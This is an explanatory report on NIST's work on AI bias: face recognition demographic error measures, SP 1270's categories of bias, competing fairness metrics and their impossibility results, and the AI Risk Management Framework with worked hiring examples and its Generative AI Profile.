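| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 100 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 0.32 |
| B | 10, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 100, 1,000 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 0.32 |

The ratio of the worst error rate to the best is easy to understand but leaves out every group in between. It therefore cannot distinguish algorithm A, which does badly for one group, from algorithm B, which does badly for four. It can also rise when an algorithm improves. If A's rate for one of its best groups fell from 10 to 5, the ratio would double although nobody was worse off.

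Dividing the worst rate by a mean takes the other groups into account, but B then looks nearly fair because most groups share its high rate. A very high rate in one group also raises the ordinary mean, so the ratio understates the disparity. The geometric mean reduces this problem.

The average distance uses all the rates but counts an unusually low rate the same as an unusually high one, so A and B get the same score. NIST also reports a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference between groups divided by the mean rate. The coefficient would be nearly three times as high for A as for B, although B has more false matches in total.

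None of these measures distinguishes A from C, which makes ten times as many errors for every group. They also weight each group equally, regardless of how many of its members use a system, and do not identify the group with the worst results. NIST partly compensates by listing the best and worst rates and comparing specific groups, such as East Africa with Eastern Europe and women with men. Its summary of false negatives is coarser because it compares only regions of birth, so an algorithm that failed more often for women in every region could still appear to perform equally across groups.

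NIST last updated these tables on 5 March 2025, so they do not cover algorithms submitted later in 2025 or in 2026. They list each algorithm separately and give no figure for the industry as a whole. In 2019 the researchers refused to average across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. NIST still says that false positive rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and now names under-representation in training data as a possible cause. This evidence does not support a general claim that the differentials have disappeared, or that they remain as large as in 2019. Making either claim about a product requires the results for its algorithm.

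### The dispute over the 2019 study

Both critics and defenders of face recognition found support in the 2019 results. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, wrote that most algorithms performed worse on black, Asian and Native American faces. That is a fair description of the false positives, but black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshot test.

Critics who treat the study as proof that face recognition is unfit for policing have a stronger case against some police uses than others. If police scan a crowd and stop anyone whose match score passes a threshold, a group with more false positives will be mistakenly stopped more often. The study gives good reason to object to using many of the algorithms this way, though it did not test surveillance video.

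Detectives often search without a threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. Every search for someone who is absent produces false candidates, whatever that person's race. Grother and colleagues considered group differences in the algorithm's false positive rate immaterial here, because the outcome depends on the human reviewers, whom they again did not test. But they warned that showing similarity scores might influence reviewers, since many algorithms give higher scores to false candidates in searches for black women. The study therefore does not show how often such searches lead police to the wrong person. Later tests of searches as police conduct them address that question more directly.

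Industry analysts emphasised that most of the error rates were low. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group in the mugshot test. This usefully corrects reports that gave only ratios, because a tiny rate can increase a hundredfold and still be small.

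But one per cent is a lenient standard. NIST had set the thresholds in that test to give white men a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, so an algorithm could be almost 100 times worse for another group and still pass. At 1 per cent, a search of 10,000 faces would be almost certain to return a false match. The association also cited a rate of 0.025 per cent for black men, only two and a half times the rate for white men, but the algorithm with that rate, Imperial's, had a rate of 0.68 per cent for American Indian women.

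The Security Industry Association (2020) cites *The Critics Were Wrong*, a paper by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Its full title makes the stronger claim that NIST's data shows the best algorithms are neither racist nor sexist. The search algorithms with no detectable false positive differential support this claim and refute the idea that every accurate system must have a large one.

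But high accuracy in NIST's rankings does not guarantee equal false positive rates. The Imperial algorithm was also among the more accurate, yet its false positive rates differed greatly between groups. The evidence on searches was also narrower. NIST's controlled search experiments used only mugshots of black and white adults aged 20 to 40. Its further comparison of search scores added Asian people but not American Indians, who had the highest false match rates in one-to-one tests.

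## 2021 to 2022: NIST's account of bias and the competing measures of fairness

NIST could count errors in its face recognition tests because it knew which photographs showed the same person. Most decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, have no known correct answers to check against.

In March 2022 NIST published guidance on bias as Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) argue that bias comes from institutions and human judgement as well as from data and software, so technical fixes alone cannot remove it. They also discuss mathematical measures of fairness, some of which a system can rarely satisfy at the same time.

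### Three categories of bias

Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups over others. People can produce it without conscious prejudice by following existing rules. It enters an AI system through the records institutions keep and their decisions about what to build.

Statistical and computational bias consists of systematic errors in data and calculation. It usually arises because a sample does not represent the population, but developers can also introduce it when they fill in missing values, discard outliers or reduce something complicated to a simple formula.

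Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, often caused by mental shortcuts that usually work well. It affects the people who choose and label the data as well as those who act on the results.

Suppose a warehouse wants a program to rank job applicants. The developers estimate "employment suitability" from proxies, or measurable stand-ins. Schwartz and colleagues mention possible proxies such as time spent in previous jobs, hours lost from work, and distance from the workplace, which may predict who will quit because of a long commute.

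Systemic bias can enter through accurate data. If past housing discrimination has left most members of one group living far from the warehouse, the distance measure will lower their scores. The record of previous jobs will also lower their scores if unreliable transport made those jobs hard to keep. Removing race from the data would not solve this, because a postcode can reveal much of the same information.

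Statistical bias enters when the developers train the program on data about current employees, most of whom live nearby. The data include few long-distance commuters, so the program cannot learn which of them tend to stay. The developers then select the version with the highest overall accuracy, which depends mainly on how accurate it is for people who live nearby.

Human bias enters when recruiters use the scores. One recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications, because a number seems objective. Another overrules low scores for applicants who fit her idea of a good worker but accepts low scores for everyone else. If the company later retrains the program on the people it hired, these decisions become part of the training data.

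Developers have three main technical methods for reducing bias. They can transform the data before training, change what the algorithm optimises during training, or adjust its outputs afterwards. Any of these might improve the scores of distant applicants, but none would provide a bus to the warehouse or change how recruiters use the scores.

Schwartz and colleagues support their argument with a field test of an online advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisement was meant to reach women as well as men, but over 20 per cent more men saw it. The algorithm was minimising cost, and women cost more to reach because they are more valuable to advertisers. An auditor reading the code would have seen only that it minimised cost, so the test is good evidence against relying on inspection of the algorithm. It is weaker evidence against technical methods in general, because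 the researchers found the problem by counting who saw the advertisement.

Some systems are not worth correcting. The German broadcaster BR24 examined a program that claimed to assess job applicants' personalities from video. Applicants scored higher if they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Equalising the scores between groups would still have left them meaningless. Schwartz and colleagues advise rejecting systems built on such spurious correlations.

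They also doubt that adding a human reviewer makes a system safe. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author, said in FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard* that nobody seems to know whether human and machine biases offset or amplify each other. The argument is therefore mainly a warning against assuming, without testing, that a reviewer makes a system safe.

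The three categories help a team look for causes, but they overlap. Training data drawn from past hires can be unrepresentative because of an institution's history, which makes the bias both statistical and systemic. The classification also provides no way to calculate how much of a gap between groups is due to each category.

### What changed after the 2021 draft

NIST had published a draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2021. Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) reviewed 313 books, articles, reports and news items for it. They organised the subject by three stages in a system's life (pre-design, design and development, and deployment) and listed types of bias alphabetically in an appendix. They argued that tackling bias separately for each use would be hard to scale.

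Many public commenters called this approach too technical. In the *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021), groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out that police officers often edit photographs before running a face search, which no review of the software would reveal. They also argued that no unbiased data set exists for American policing, so developers cannot solve the problem by sampling more carefully. They wanted NIST to ask first whether anyone should build a given system.

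The draft was less narrow than this criticism implies. It discussed social context at length and advised developers to abandon systems based on bad science. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology acknowledged the discussion of context but objected that the conclusion returned to technical requirements. FedScoop reported that another 34 organisations, including the NAACP, made 12 recommendations and wanted NIST to connect the analysis of AI risk with that of discrimination.

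Reva Schwartz, the lead author, said in NIST's announcement of the final text that the main change was a new emphasis on the social context in which people use AI, and that many commenters had stressed this. The three categories of bias became the text's organising scheme. The authors added a section on discrimination law, which they attributed to the comments, and a discussion of fairness measures. They also made testing and evaluation a fourth stage that continues throughout a system's life.

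Some smaller changes match particular requests. In comments that NIST published, the security company OneSpan asked NIST to group the types of bias, and Mike Zajko of the University of British Columbia objected to the draft's definition of societal bias as a by-product of human cognition. He argued that sexism, for instance, is a product of a social hierarchy. The final text has a different definition, based on bias for or against social groups. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) asked for more monitoring after deployment and for ways to dispute a system's decisions, and the final text recommends both.

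NIST did not accept every suggestion. The draft quoted an argument that the public does not need to trust individual AI systems if expert auditors vouch for them. The Center for Democracy & Technology called this conclusion incorrect, because marginalised communities may distrust the experts and be better than them at detecting bias. The quotation remains in the final text.

### Four measures and the four-fifths rule

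Schwartz and colleagues name many kinds of fairness measure without giving formulas. The most common measures compare probabilities between groups. In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant can do the job, D = 1 means the program recommends an interview, and S is the program's score between 0 and 1. The vertical bar means "given that".

- Demographic parity requires the program to recommend the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
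- Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the program to treat able applicants alike in both groups, and unable applicants alike in both groups: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity requires a recommendation to be right equally often in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).
- Calibration requires every score to mean what it appears to mean in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s. Of the applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70 per cent should be able in both groups.

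A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the program recommends everyone who scores above 0.6, and most of those people score near 0.9 in one group but near 0.65 in the other, its recommendations will be right more often in the first group.

American enforcement agencies have used a looser version of demographic parity to examine hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, as Schwartz and colleagues quoted it in 2022 from federal guidelines on employee selection, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if:

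group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate < 0.8

A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself prove disparate impact. Courts also ask whether the difference could be due to chance, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the warehouse. In group A, 50 per cent can do the job, and in group B, 20 per cent can. In both groups, the program recommends 80 per cent of the able applicants and 20 per cent of the others.

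| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Able applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Able and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Not able but recommended | 100 | 160 |
| All recommended | 500 | 320 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 50% |

The program has equal error rates but fails demographic parity, and its ratio of selection rates is 0.64, well below four-fifths. It also fails predictive parity, because half of the applicants it recommends from group B could not do the job, compared with a fifth of those from group A. An interviewer would notice this and might start to trust the program's recommendations for group B less.

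To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have to recommend 80 more people from group B. If it picked them at random from the 680 the program rejected, only about five of the 80 would be able to do the job. The employer could also reach 0.8 by recommending 100 fewer people from group A, which would help nobody in group B.

Comparing groups is not enough to assess every legal claim. Schwartz and colleagues note that under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may break the law if an algorithm screens out one person because of a disability, even if disabled applicants as a group score well.

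### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the example comes from the groups' different base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of able applicants whom the program recommends, and f the share of unable applicants whom it recommends. The group's selection rate is:

p × t + (1 − p) × f

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates can be equal only when t equals f. The program would then recommend able and unable applicants at the same rate, so it would be no better than chance at identifying able applicants.

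Predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Let v be the share of recommendations that are right. The ratio of wrong recommendations to right ones is (1 − v) / v, which must equal (1 − p)f / (p × t). Rearranging gives:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

If v and t are the same in both groups, f must differ whenever p does. Suppose the employer wants recommendations to be right 80 per cent of the time in group B, as they are in group A, and still wants to recommend 80 per cent of able applicants. The false positive rate in group B must then fall from 20 to 5 per cent. The program would recommend 40 unable applicants from group B instead of 160, bringing the group's total recommendations to 200. Achieving predictive parity would therefore lower the selection ratio from 0.64 to 0.40, a worse result under the four-fifths rule.

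Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups have different base rates, a program with predictive parity cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups. The result assumes that the program recommends some able and some unable people in each group, so it does not apply to a program with no false positives.

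Her paper was relevant to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that high-risk ratings proved correct at about the same rate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

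Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated in each group;
- people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in each group;
- people for whom it is false have the same average score in each group.

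All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of able applicants and y is the average score of the others, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. In group A, where p is 0.5, y must equal 1 − x. In group B, where p is 0.2, y must equal a quarter of 1 − x. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means every able applicant scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

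These theorems rule out exact equality on all the measures, but the differences may be small. If group B's base rate were 48 per cent instead of 20, the same program would have a selection ratio of 0.98, and its recommendations would be right 79 per cent of the time in group B and 80 per cent in group A. Schwartz and colleagues also report the impossibility results, but add that a developer can still reduce bias while achieving good performance.

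### Choosing by harm, or changing the decision

One reply to the impossibility results is to choose the measure that corresponds to the most serious harm. An able applicant whom the program rejects loses a chance at a job, so an employer might equalise false negative rates and tolerate other differences. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a criterion of this kind in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). For a program that recommends jailing people before trial, the false positive rate may matter more. A doctor who compares patients' risk scores needs calibration. Demographic parity suits the science careers advertisement, since it was meant to reach both sexes and was suitable for anyone.

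This reply narrows the choice but does not always settle it, because people disagree about whose harm matters most. A court that relies on a risk rating wants it to be equally reliable for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk.

The other main reply is to keep the score but change the decision based on it. The warehouse could interview the recommended applicants and offer everyone else a short practical test. Suppose the test passes half of the remaining able applicants and nobody else. It would add 50 interviewees from group A and 20 from group B, and the false negative rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent in both groups. The selection ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.62, even though more able people from both groups would get an interview. But the employer would have to give 1,180 tests, and if it had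 only ten jobs to fill, most able applicants would still not be hired.

An employer could also use a different score threshold for each group. Schwartz and colleagues warn that methods that rely on demographic information carry more legal risk in regulated fields, where treating people differently because of race or sex may be unlawful. In employment and consumer finance, practitioners are more likely to change the program's inputs or settings.

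Both replies take the base rates as given, although the three categories of bias give reasons to question them. Schwartz and colleagues cite health systems that used past medical costs to predict who would need care. This severely underestimated the needs of groups with poor access to care, including African Americans, because low spending did not mean good health. Equal error rates measured against spending would have hidden the problem. In the warehouse example, group B's low base rate might reflect unfair ratings, which the employer should correct, or a lack of transport, which it could address by running a bus. If a real difference in qualifications remained after both changes, the employer would still have to choose between the measures of fairness.

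### Whether NIST should have chosen a measure

In Special Publication 1270, Schwartz and colleagues conclude that fairness depends on context and cannot be reduced to a concise mathematical definition. They advise organisations to consult the people affected, stay consistent with established legal standards and write down how they will measure bias. They do not say which measure to use, so an employer could follow all of this advice and still not know whether to equalise selection rates or error rates.

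Doug Verret, an engineer, wrote in the comments published by NIST that the draft lacked "a clear set of principles that teaches me how to generalize". The Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the draft did not define "risk" and "harm". It proposed that NIST either define the terms or explicitly assign the task to authorities in each field.

There is a good case for leaving the choice of measure open. The guidance covers lending, medicine, policing and advertising, where mistakes cause different harms and different laws apply. NIST has no authority to decide whose interests should prevail, and the courts do not apply a single test either. One official measure would encourage developers to optimise for it and neglect other measures, as some did with face recognition benchmarks.

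This leaves a vendor free to choose whichever measure makes its product look best. The seller of the warehouse program could truthfully advertise identical error rates even though the program fails the four-fifths rule. Schwartz and colleagues partly address this by warning that inconsistent measures make bias harder to manage, but they do not advise organisations to choose a measure before seeing the results. NIST could have recommended this, and asked organisations to report the other measures too, without deciding which one matters most. An employer that has the counts in the table above can calculate selection rates, error rates and predictive parity with almost no extra work.

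Cynthia Khoo of the Georgetown centre told FedScoop that the final text did not need revisiting because it was a framework for more specific guidance. She said its success would depend on whether it had kept people from building or deploying harmful systems by the time that guidance appeared. NIST kept the three categories in the AI RMF, which it published ten months later.

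## 2021 to 2024: the AI Risk Management Framework

An employer that has read NIST's guidance on bias still has to decide who will test a hiring program, how often, and what to do if the results are bad. The AI RMF is NIST's voluntary guidance on how to organise such decisions. It covers many risks besides bias, and any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can apply it.

### How NIST wrote the framework

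Congress had ordered NIST to write the framework, and NIST began with a public request for information and a concept paper, and held three workshops. It published drafts for comment on 17 March and 18 August 2022, announcing the first together with its guidance on bias. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it.

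NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A résumé screener that often swaps two equally good candidates may therefore pose a smaller risk than one that occasionally rejects everyone who applied using a screen reader. NIST wanted the framework to suit organisations of every size and sector, so it contains no technical requirements for particular products.

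### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and continues to do so under the expected conditions;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them;
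- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system produced an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation has dealt with harmful bias and discrimination.

Validity and reliability are the foundation for the other characteristics. Accountability and transparency affect all of them, because it is hard to establish whether an opaque system is safe or fair. The wording of the last item separates fairness from the management of bias. NIST's example is a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups but that people with disabilities cannot use.

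Improving one characteristic can weaken another. A complicated model may predict job performance better than a short list of rules, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to understand. Privacy techniques can also make results less accurate when data are scarce, which affects decisions about fairness. Suppose an employer protects applicants' privacy by adding a random number between −5 and 5 to every count it publishes. If it rejected 500 qualified men, the published count would be wrong by at most 1 per cent, but if it rejected ten qualified applicants with a disability, the count could be anything from 5 to 15.

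NIST acknowledges that measuring the size of such a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to make the choice openly and to justify it.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

The main part of the AI RMF consists of four functions, which NIST divides into categories and subcategories. The table gives the size of each function, based on NIST's own edition and AGORA's archived copy, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*.

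| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and limits | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its use and the people it may affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and monitors its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions usually apply to one system at a time. A category states a broad result, and its subcategories state narrower ones. For example, the category Measure 2 is that "AI systems are evaluated for trustworthy characteristics". Subcategory 2.11 is that the organisation has evaluated the fairness and bias issues it identified under Map and documented the results. NIST's Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for achieving each subcategory.

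The subcategories describe results, so organisations can choose their own methods. They can also choose which subcategories to apply. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and continue with Map, but it lets them perform the functions in any order and says the functions are not a checklist.

Achieving a single subcategory can therefore mean less than it seems to. An employer could achieve Measure 2.11 with a well-documented evaluation that found severe discrimination. Acting on that finding falls under the Manage function.

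### Testing and monitoring under Measure

Under Measure, an organisation first chooses methods for measuring the risks it identified under Map, starting with the most serious, and records any risks it will not or cannot measure. This record is useful because, as NIST points out, a risk that can't be measured properly is not necessarily small.

The AI Risk Management Framework says that people who did not build an AI system should take part in regular assessments of it. Ideally, those who verify and validate the system are also different from those who test and evaluate it. Testing continues throughout the system's life. Before developers build a model, testers check the assumptions behind its design and data. They then assess the model, and test the whole system when the organisation connects it to other software and to real users. Once the system is in use, they track errors, recalibrate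 the model and look for new effects.

Measure 2 contains 13 of the Measure function's 22 subcategories. It calls for testing AI systems under conditions similar to those of actual use, and for documenting the test data, the metrics and the limits of the results. NIST's *Measure*, a page of the Playbook, advises developers who use a proxy for a quality such as "hireability" to demonstrate that the proxy measures what they claim. The last subcategory calls for evaluating the tests themselves, because a metric can be too simple or developers can learn to game it.

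For fairness, NIST suggests these steps:

1. Identify the possible harms, such as losing an opportunity, receiving worse service or being stereotyped.
2. Identify the groups that might suffer them, including combinations such as older women.
3. Measure the harms with a general fairness measure, if one is appropriate, and with measures designed for the particular use in collaboration with the people affected.
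4. Examine which differences matter in context.
5. Look for further differences within groups and between combinations of groups.

The second and fifth steps can require a lot of data. An employer that compares two sexes, five age bands and five racial groups has 50 combinations. If it tests a program on 1,000 qualified applicants, each combination contains 20 people on average, and in a combination of that size, one more wrong rejection raises the false negative rate by five percentage points.

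NIST also advises organisations to set a limit on how large a difference they will accept, though it does not suggest a figure, and to decide what they will do if a system exceeds that limit.

NIST recommends that once a system is in use, its operators compare its results with those from earlier tests and set alerts for unusual outputs and for "drift", which occurs when the people or conditions a system encounters no longer match those it was built for. They should also check outputs against correct answers as these become available, and give people a way to report problems and appeal against decisions. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the groups that had criticised NIST's 2021 draft on bias, interprets the framework's Measure function as a call for regular testing, including of fairness.

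### The four functions applied to a résumé screener

Suppose a hospital group receives 6,000 applications a year for billing clerk jobs. It wants to buy a tool that scores each résumé and rejects those below a certain score.

Under Govern, the hospital enters the tool in its inventory of AI systems and names an executive responsible for it. Its lawyers write a memo on employment law, which covers whether the vendor reduces bias by using applicants' race or sex, a method NIST warns may be unlawful. The purchase contract gives the hospital the right to run its own tests. A written policy requires that the selection rate for either sex be at least four-fifths of the other's and that the two sexes' false negative rates differ by no more than five percentage points.

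In the Map function, the hospital describes how it will use the tool and assesses the likely effects. It records that the tool will screen applicants only for billing jobs, and defines "qualified" as having two years of relevant experience or a recognised certificate. Recruiters and a local group for disabled jobseekers review the plan. They warn that the tool might penalise people who have taken time off work for illness or to care for children, so the hospital adds this to its list of risks.

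The Measure function produces a test report. Two recruiters who cannot see the tool's scores judge 800 recent applications against the written definition, and the hospital then runs the same applications through the tool.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified but rejected | 30 | 48 |
| False negative rate | 15% | 24% |
| Accepted by the tool, qualified or not | 210 | 188 |
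| Selection rate | 52.5% | 47% |

The ratio of selection rates is 0.90, which is within the first limit, but the false negative rates differ by nine points, which exceeds the second.

NIST asks for measures of uncertainty along with test results. The standard error of the difference between the two false negative rates is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 200) ≈ 0.039

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1 to 17 points. The hospital has good evidence that the tool treats qualified women worse, but cannot be sure that the true gap exceeds five points. The report also notes that too few applicants disclosed a disability for the hospital to calculate an error rate for them.

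In the Manage function, an organisation makes a decision and gives its reasons. NIST advises organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits and to consider whether AI is the right solution. At four minutes per résumé, reading every one would take recruiters about 400 hours a year, so the hospital decides the tool is worth correcting. The vendor discovers the tool deducts points for gaps in employment and removes the deduction. In a new test of the same size, the tool rejects 16 per cent of qualified men and 18 per cent of qualified women.

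The two-point gap meets the limit, but the confidence interval runs from 5 points in women's favour to 9 points in men's. To reduce the margin of error to three points, the hospital would have to test about 1,200 qualified applicants of each sex, or four-fifths of a year's qualified applicants. The executive approves the tool for six months on the condition that recruiters read a random tenth of the résumés it rejects. Reading them would take about 20 hours over a year and would show how many qualified people the tool rejects, which the hospital's hiring records would not. The decision memo also describes the remaining risk, gives applicants a way to appeal and names the person who can switch the tool off.

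### The Generative AI Profile

A Profile applies the AI RMF to a particular sector, technology or use. NIST gave hiring and fair housing as examples in 2023. An organisation can also write a "current" Profile of how it manages AI now and a "target" Profile of what it wants to achieve, then compare the two to see what is missing.

NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024, under the executive order that Trump later rescinded. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST still lists it among its guidance.

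| Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and emissions needed to train and run models |
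| Harmful bias or homogenization | Stereotypes, worse performance for some groups, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust, unnecessary distrust or emotional entanglement |
| Information integrity | Large-scale production of false or misleading content |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the models themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets |
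| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other suppliers that nobody has checked properly |

NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in 2024. About 35 pages of suggested actions follow, arranged by the AI RMF's functions and subcategories. Most of the actions concern governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident reporting.

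The Profile extends the AI RMF's treatment of bias beyond decisions about individuals. An image generator may show mostly white men when a user asks for pictures of judges or chief executives, which NIST calls a representational harm. A language model may also work less well in some languages and dialects. If people assume that it works equally well for everyone, speakers of those languages and dialects could end up worse off than if nobody had used AI.

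That comparison deals with a difficulty in calling a disparity harmful. Suppose a chatbot helps all applicants write better résumés but helps native English speakers most. People may disagree about whether it has harmed the others, because some may compare them with native speakers and some with how they did before the chatbot existed. NIST concentrates on examples in which AI leaves somebody worse off than they would be without it. These are the clearest cases, but they give less guidance on unequal benefits, which matter when applicants compete for the same job.

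The Profile also covers homogenization, in which a system's outputs become too similar. NIST warns of a related problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same model for important decisions and so make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 5. Real employers' errors are never fully independent, so the true increase would be smaller. But no employer could discover the problem by testing its own system, because each system's error rate would be 20 per cent in either case.

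NIST is also planning a Profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published on 7 April 2026, outlines its aims, which include rigorous TEVV, resistance to attack and systems that fail safely. Sheh and Stanley intend the Profile to address the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, but none of their eight examples of AI systems concerns fairness between groups.

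### Who uses the framework

Some federal departments have adapted the AI RMF to their own fields. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists a State Department profile on AI and human rights, intended for governments, companies and civil society. In September 2024 a group funded by the Department of Labor published a version for hiring, with particular attention to disabled applicants. These documents show that agencies found the framework a useful starting point for advising others, but not how many agencies follow it when they buy or use AI themselves.

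Companies have a legal reason to follow the Generative AI Profile. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) suggests that a company that does so may be able to cite this in its defence against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement. The law firm did not cite a court that had accepted this defence.

Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, writes that organisations in the United States have widely adopted the AI RMF and that more than 100 contributed to it. His only source is the framework itself, which NIST published before anybody could have adopted it, and commenting on a draft doesn't show that an organisation used the final text. A credible adoption figure would require a survey that reported whom it asked, how it selected them and what it counted as use. Without a definition of use, a company that has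 only read the AI RMF and one that has applied all 72 subcategories could both count as adopters.

State laws are firmer evidence of influence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The maker of a conventional résumé scorer might need to rely on another framework, because the Profile is about generative AI.

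Colorado gave the voluntary framework a larger role by writing it into its 2024 act on high-risk AI. As passed, the act required companies that used AI for important decisions about jobs, loans or housing to run a risk management programme, and made the AI RMF one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that followed the framework also had a defence if it found and corrected a violation. Legislators later postponed these duties from February to June 2026 to allow time to reconsider them, so the 2024 text may not reflect what Colorado employers must do now.

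Such laws give companies a reason to do work that NIST cannot require. They are also difficult for courts to apply, because NIST wrote the framework as a set of options, and a judge would have to decide how many of them a company must adopt to comply.

### Thresholds, certification and evidence of results

NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The hospital chose its own five-point limit. Another hospital could set the limit at 15 points, use the original tool and still truthfully claim to have followed the AI RMF. NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks, for example when it is already causing severe harm. But the organisation usually decides what is unacceptable, and because it may perform the functions in any order, it could set its limit after seeing the results.

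Other governments set more of the rules in advance. Etemad describes Canada's federal rules, which sort automated decision systems into four levels by impact, and the EU's AI Act, which requires formal assessments of high-risk systems. He also criticises NIST for not showing how the AI RMF corresponds to particular laws, though his company has an interest in the alternative he proposes.

NIST leaves the limits open because acceptable risk depends on the context, which is much the same reason it did not choose a fairness measure. A strict limit could also be impossible to check, as the hospital's wide confidence interval shows. NIST tells organisations to follow the limits that regulators or professional bodies in their field have already set, and to define reasonable ones where none exist. NIST has good reasons not to set one number for all AI systems. Those reasons are weaker for a Profile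 that covers a single use, where NIST could at least recommend a minimum sample size and give examples of reasonable limits.

NIST does not certify organisations or products under the AI RMF. A vendor can advertise that its product "aligns with NIST" after applying a few of the framework's subcategories, and a buyer has no certificate to check. Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

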